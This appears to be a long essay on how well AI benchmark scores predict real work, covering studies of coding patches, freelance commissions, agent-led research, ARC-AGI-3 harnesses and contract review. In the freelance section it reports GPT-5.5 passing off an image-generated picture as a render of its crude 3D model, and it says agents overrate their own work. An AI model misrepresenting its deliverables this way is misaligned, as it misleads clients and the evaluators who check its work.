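Beginners got much more out of models when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or to about three and a half times its former level. The paper calls this 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. In one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. On several of the benchmarks, beginners with models did about as well as the models alone, or better, so they lost little of the models' ability. The exception to these gains was a long-form virology benchmark, where people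 with models scored 0.534 and people without them 0.582.

The contrast makes it more likely that the physical work itself, and not just the users' questions, limited the laboratory results. But the two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

### Patches that pass the tests

In software, researchers can hold the work fixed and change only the judge. SWE-bench Verified leaves the verdict to automated tests, but the people who look after a real project also have to live with the new code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked whether they would accept it. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.)

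METR recruited four people who maintain three of the projects in the benchmark and had them review 296 fixes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a fix came from a person or a model. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which had previously been accepted into the projects, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

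This last figure shows how much maintainers' decisions vary. METR allowed for this variation by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent becomes 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated test score, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half the fixes that passed the tests.

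Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. An automated test that checks only what the code does can't detect bad style, so the study clearly identifies something the benchmark doesn't measure. It also shows that the tests miss some real mistakes.

The tests can also reject good fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write them to check one particular change. METR had maintainers review the other 31 fixes, which had failed the tests. The maintainers accepted a failed fix for only one of the 27 problems involved, so overly strict tests made little difference in this sample. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many more faults, but it concentrated on problems that models kept failing, where one would expect to find them.

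METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. So although the study shows that passing the tests isn't the same as doing the job, we can't tell from it whether a model was unable to follow a project's conventions or hadn't been told about them.

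### Freelance commissions

Clients usually care about the whole of a piece of work, including the parts that are hard to mark automatically. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed freelance projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analyses. The projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less. An AI system receives the client's brief and files for each project, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

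When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* appeared in October 2025, the best system, Manus, automated 2.5 per cent of the projects, and GPT-5 automated 1.7 per cent. Of the failed projects, 46 per cent were of poor quality, sometimes with childlike drawings, and 36 per cent were incomplete, for example because a video stopped early. In some architectural projects, the house changed from one picture to the next. Some projects had more than one fault.

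Scores have since risen sharply. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November leaderboard with 41.3 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8. The half-point gap between the last two is about one project in 240, which is too small to rank them, but Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be luck.

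Part of the increase up to July came from changes in how the models were run. The first systems had a budget of up to $30 for each project. By July, the evaluators allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave the models up to 24 hours and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. According to the Center for AI Safety, this helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. To find out how much of the increase came from better models, someone would have to run the old models with the new tools and budgets.

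The evaluators' experience with an automatic judge gives a real example of a score that ranks models well and still misleads. They built an AI agent to decide whether clients would accept the work, and adjusted it until it gave older models the same overall pass rate as human evaluators did, about 3 per cent. They then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
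| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.90 across the models, so the automatic judge was reliable for comparing models, but it overestimated how much work they could do by a factor of two or three. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture that was supposed to show that model but had been made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch, and current agents have trouble operating the programs needed to do that.

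The models' success rates were level or slightly higher on projects that had taken people longer. A model can finish in minutes some artwork that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe music that a skilled musician could write down quickly. A client therefore can't use the time a job would take a person to judge whether a model will manage it.

The Remote Labor Index measures work far more directly than an exam does, but its designers left out jobs that involve talking to the client, physical labour or months of waiting to see whether the work succeeded. Brand and Burnham, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), expect progress on such benchmarks to go with greater usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. In every project, someone has already turned the client's wishes into a clear brief and gathered the files.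 Benzon thought imposing this kind of structure might be the hardest part of what people do.

Within those limits, the index can show that an ability carries over. If evaluators judge that a client would accept 41 per cent of a model's work, the model can do a good deal of freelance work that a person has specified properly. A failure is harder to interpret. A model may deliver an incomplete video because it can't edit video, because it ran out of money, or because it didn't check its work and would have fixed the problem if the client had complained.

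### Original research

AI agents have beaten human experts at some research tasks that a program can score, such as making a small language model train more efficiently. But a researcher also has to decide which ideas to test and what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built for. Since neither had been published, the agents could not have read the answers. The papers' own authors graded the results.

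Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on powerful computers. It could also ask AI reviewers for comments. The authors marked the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the best. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering very well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. These people knew the technology and clearly underestimated it, contrary to Brooks's first law. The original authors found the agents' early hypotheses similar to their own, and the agents produced a few minor findings that interested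 them.

The agents had trouble deciding what to do with these abilities. Both began with ambitious ideas and dropped them after small tests that could not show whether the ideas worked. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, and when none worked, it concluded that the model's internal signals were useless for the task. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called this conclusion a "huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use, although both had instructions to use what was left.

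The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at producing it. They also acknowledge that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. Showing that the reviewers can judge quality would require testing them on good papers too.

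A different model in different software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had similar results on one of the questions. Together with the agents' large unspent budgets, this makes it less likely that a poor setup was to blame. Of the studies described here, this one gives the best evidence that models lacked an ability the work required, the judgement to see that an answer wasn't good enough and start again. The evidence is still limited, because there were only two questions and the markers knew that an AI had written the papers and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way.

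No human researcher supervised the agents' thinking. A supervisor might have told an agent on the first day that its dataset was too small, which could have changed the next five days. The study measured whether an agent could carry out a research project alone, so it doesn't show how much the same agent would contribute if somebody competent checked its plan every morning.

Sending AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers instead has its own problems. Sakana, an AI company, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop, and one passed review. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a system can do research reliably, especially if its developer submits several papers and reports only the successes.

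### Has the gap narrowed?

Models can get better at work without their scores becoming a better guide to it. If a model's score rises from 50 to 80 while its success at work rises from 20 to 50, it has become much more useful, but the score still overstates its success by 30 points. The studies give good evidence that models have improved at real tasks, but much less evidence that the gap between scores and success at work has narrowed.

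There is also evidence of improvement outside freelance commissions. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of models' performance on more than 6,000 tasks from American job descriptions. The researchers found that models improve gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few. This fits the strong correlations among benchmarks. The tasks all involved text and were ones a language model could attempt, so the results don't cover laboratory work or meetings with clients.

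For software, METR could compare the trends in test scores and maintainers' judgements directly, but the results are compatible with a gap between the two that is growing, stable or shrinking. The adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When only the leading model at each date was included, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the comparison came out in 2025.

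The automatic judge of freelance work is a clearer cause for concern, because it overestimated only the newer models. Perhaps newer models are better at making work that looks finished, so a superficial check passes more of it. If so, evaluators who measure how a score relates to real work will have to measure it again for later models.

These studies don't yet show a trend in the other fields. The medical experiment used models from 2024, and the laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025. Repeating either with current models would test whether as much of the models' knowledge still fails to reach users. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their research experiment with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

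## What evidence would support a claim of broad competence?

Giving a model real work is slow and expensive, and the results cover only the kinds of work that somebody tried. A short test would be enough to show broad competence if nothing could pass it without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. In *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004), a chapter first published in 1985, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that Alan Turing had assumed this about the Turing test. Dennett called it the quick-probe assumption.

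### A quick probe

Dennett illustrated the idea with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. These are a tiny part of what makes a city great, but a place that has them all usually has much else. A small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a minor Rembrandt. The test works because towns have no reason to do this, whereas AI developers have strong reasons to raise their scores.

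*The flawed Turing test*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example. A school inspector is impressed by pupils who can answer questions about 18th-century France and prime numbers and play Mozart. Then the inspector learns that the principal expected these questions and that the pupils have studied nothing else for three years. The pupils have learned something, but their answers no longer show how well educated they are in general.

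Making the test harder doesn't necessarily solve this. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, imagines a committee that counts people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock. Critics object that there is more to strength than lifting one rock, and that somebody might use a trick to lift it. The committee responds by raising the weight to 25 tonnes. This makes a trick less likely, but the test still covers only one kind of lifting.

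An examiner who can ask anything is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. A candidate can memorise the answers to 200 questions. But if the examiner can choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each of ten turns, there are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible conversations, and nobody could store a reply for every one. To do well in most of them, a candidate needs some general way of producing replies. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) compares the Turing test to a procedure in computer science where a checker sets unpredictable challenges. A bluffer with an independent 50% chance of surviving each challenge would survive ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. The examiner can also follow up on a weak answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list. According to a 1986 summary by Oscar Firschein, *Turing Tests*, Dennett thought the unrestricted test was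 "plenty strong if well used" and complained about cheapened versions of it.

Turing had a brief test in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, a machine would meet his criterion if an average questioner had no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. At the end of the twentieth century, entrants to an annual competition came nowhere near this. In 2025, the blog post *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* responded to an article in Nature about language models having killed the test.

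Part of the quick-probe assumption holds for current chatbots. Models that can converse about almost anything can also write working code, improve law students' drafting and solve very hard mathematics problems, so whatever allows them to converse is clearly more than a conversational trick.

Some weaknesses don't show up in a conversation. An examiner who questioned Kirgis and colleagues' research agents for an hour on the first day might well have thought they were competent researchers, because their poor judgement became obvious only as the work went on.

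A short interview works better with people than with machines because the interviewer already knows so much about people. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* argues that a conversation can reveal how well a person thinks, but that we never use it to establish that the person thinks at all. Similarly, an employer assumes that an applicant will remember next week what she agreed to today, but would have to check whether a machine will.

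### A stated argument for validity

Test makers can at least say what they think a score shows and why, as Kane advised. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how often the makers of LLM benchmarks do this. They searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 matches. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. From those, 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

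| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half the definitions that were given (47.8 per cent) were of things whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. The choice of questions was another problem, since 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks drew only on data that happened to be readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it does with larger numbers, where LLMs struggle.

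Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. GSM8K's makers also called it useful for probing informal reasoning, but Bean and colleagues wanted a clearer account of how solving these problems relates to logical reasoning in general.

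The review measures what papers report, which is only a rough guide to how well their benchmarks work. A benchmark may predict performance elsewhere even if its makers never discussed whether it does. The experts' answers also involved a lot of judgement. Two experts reviewed the same paper in 46 cases, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

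One part of a validity argument is easy to check with published scores. Kearns explains that benchmarks for the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI's comparison showed that benchmarks in different categories correlate almost as closely as benchmarks in the same category, so labels such as "mathematics" and "coding" don't mean very much by this standard.

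### Unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet proposes testing people and machines on tasks they could not have practised. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. On this definition, if two chess players start with equally little knowledge and reach the same standard, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000, the first shows more intelligence. A chess tournament could not measure this difference, because it tests only how well they play now.

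Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks put this idea into practice. The first two versions consist of static puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third, then still in development, as a set of interactive environments that test exploration, planning and memory. ARC-AGI-3 is in effect a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the moves do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Before the launch, its makers tested about 500 members of the public. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with the median for the people who completed that level.

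ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the first scores as 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what tools it can use and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains.

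ARC Prize's standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also kept Astra's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI switched on the same two features.

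ARC Prize now publishes both of Astra's scores, and each describes the model together with its software. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would do badly too, so the lower score probably understates how well Astra can learn a game. But a company that runs Astra in software with the same restrictions should expect results closer to the lower score.

Like the 1960s program ANALOGY, a harness could also contain some of its programmers' thinking, such as hints about the games. Astra's better harness seems free of this problem, because OpenAI uses both features in its ordinary products. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger effect for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. This is the company's claim about its own software, but if it is right, the lower score was poor evidence that Opus 5 lacked the ability.

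The human standard also needs careful interpretation. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones. Both can be true if at least one person solved each game but few people solved all of them efficiently. In a run with the better harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines, and acknowledges that it didn't.

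This is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly. ARC Prize does not claim that it shows general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. They belong to what Brooks called a closed world. Unfamiliar games also become familiar once their type is public, because developers can train their models on similar ones. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise from under 1 per cent came from such training.

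### Demand profiles

A user usually wants to know whether a model can do a particular new task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict this by rating tasks and models on the same scales. (Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study of whether models fail where people would.) Their method has four steps:

1. They wrote instructions for rating a question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven of these concern abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern areas of knowledge, and two concern how unusual the question is and how long it takes.
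2. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.
3. They gave the questions to 15 models. For each model and scale, they plotted success against the level of demand, using only questions that made no higher demand on any other scale. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. For each model, they trained a separate program to predict from a question's ratings, and from how easy the answer is to guess, whether the model would get it right.

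A later version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), appeared in Nature and applies the scales to four benchmarks that supposedly measure reasoning. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K but 13.3 per cent on the harder part of OlymMATH, a set of competition problems. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while typical hard OlymMATH problems demand around 4 or 5. Whether such a model "can reason" therefore depends on how much reasoning the question requires. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the model scored 59.1 per cent, slightly below its 61.8 per cent on the easier part of OlymMATH. GPQA demands less reasoning than those problems but more knowledge of natural and applied science.

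The accuracy score is how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1. The table shows averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones, and compares the method with a language model that learned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

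| Questions to predict | Using demand ratings | Using the text |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings are most useful for the least familiar questions, but even there the program puts two questions in the wrong order a quarter of the time. Its probabilities are fairly accurate on average, though, and differ from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks.

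Microsoft's *ADeLe* says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from the 2025 version, in which the method scored 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. It scored 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. These scores are not percentages of correct predictions. OpenAI's o1 answered 84 per cent of all the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success for o1 would be right 84 per cent of the time but score only 0.5 on this measure.

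A model fails half the time on questions at its own ability level. Suppose a model has an ability of 4.3, and its odds of success fall by a factor of about 4.5 with each extra level of demand. It will succeed at least 99 per cent of the time only on questions at about level 1.2 or below.

Demand profiles avoid the mistake Brooks described, because they predict a model's success from its own past results without assuming that its abilities go together as a person's do. They can't predict failures caused by something the scales don't measure. The first version covers only text and has few very hard questions, and its newest models are now old. Even the new benchmarks in this study have clear questions and answers that software can mark, so we don't know how well the ratings would predict success with a confused client.

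### Trial periods

An employer who is unsure about an applicant can hire her for a trial period of a few months. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* recommends the same for LLMs, and describes a trial as a more direct measure that avoids complex questions about validation. The company, which runs school writing assessments, found an AI tool excellent at noticing when a teacher had uploaded a blank page, but ChatGPT worse than people at judging writing.

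A trial period removes the need to extrapolate from an exam to the job, but it leaves some questions about validity, including whether the trial was long enough to reveal rare mistakes. If a model makes a serious mistake in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 60 cases without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be about 5 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 cases without a serious mistake, which is 600 hours of work if an expert needs two hours to check each case.

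A claim of broad competence also depends on whether the trial covered the work that comes later. When a new employee's trial leaves gaps, her manager can fill them with what he knows about people. If she handled routine customers well in March, he can be fairly confident that she will at least recognise an unusual one in November and ask for help. A model's good results in March don't justify the same confidence. Even among people, Sackett and colleagues found that work samples predicted job performance only moderately. For models, larger samples such as the Remote Labor Index cover many kinds of work but still leave out talking to the client.

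### Giving contract review to a model that has passed the bar

Suppose a firm receives 2,000 supplier contracts a year and wants a model to read them first, approve the sound ones, and send any with a serious problem to a lawyer. The model's developer reports that it has passed a bar exam.

The firm should first find out which model, harness and instructions produced that result, whether it can buy the same combination, and whether the questions were public before the model's training. If the answers are satisfactory, the pass is reasonable evidence that the model knows basic contract law. A contract reviewer also has to notice when a definition on page 3 changes the meaning of a clause on page 60, and when a clause is missing, which may be the worst problem in the contract. The reviewer must also know the firm's own policies, such as how much liability it will accept, which no exam covers.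 Rating some of the firm's contracts on scales like Zhou and colleagues' would show whether they demand more sustained attention than the exam did.

It then needs a test made from its own files, which are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Contracts that later led to disputes are especially useful because the firm knows what a reviewer should have noticed. Say that it chooses 300 old contracts, 60 of which have a serious problem, and gives them to the model and to the junior lawyers who do the work now. The figures are invented:

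| | Model | Junior lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problems missed, out of 60 | 3 | 6 |
| Sound contracts sent on unnecessarily, out of 240 | 48 | 24 |

The firm has to count the two kinds of mistake separately. If only 5 per cent of its contracts have a serious problem, a model that passed every contract would be right 95 per cent of the time but catch none of the bad ones. The model in the table would miss about 5 of the 100 bad contracts each year and send the other 95 to lawyers, along with 380 sound ones, so the lawyers would read 475 contracts instead of 2,000. But three misses in 60 are compatible with a true miss rate from 1 to 14 per cent, so the firm might miss as many as 14 bad contracts a year. The difference between three misses and six is also too small to show that the model is better than the junior lawyers.

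A senior lawyer should then test the model without a fixed script. She can move a limit on liability into an appendix, swap the two parties' obligations or delete a clause, and see whether the model's assessment changes as it should. She can also ask it to explain a warning and check that the clause it cites exists. The staff who will use the model should take part too, because they might ignore a correct warning or fail to give the model the appendix.

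If the firm goes ahead, it will need a way to notice mistakes, because nobody will be reading the contracts that the model passes. The model would pass about 1,525 contracts a year, including only 5 bad ones, so a lawyer who checked a random 100 would have less than a one in three chance of finding even one bad contract. The firm can learn more by regularly mixing contracts with known problems into the ones the model reviews. It should also repeat the original test whenever the developer changes the model or the harness. Repeating the test takes much less work than building it, because the lawyers have already agreed on the right answers for all 300 contracts.
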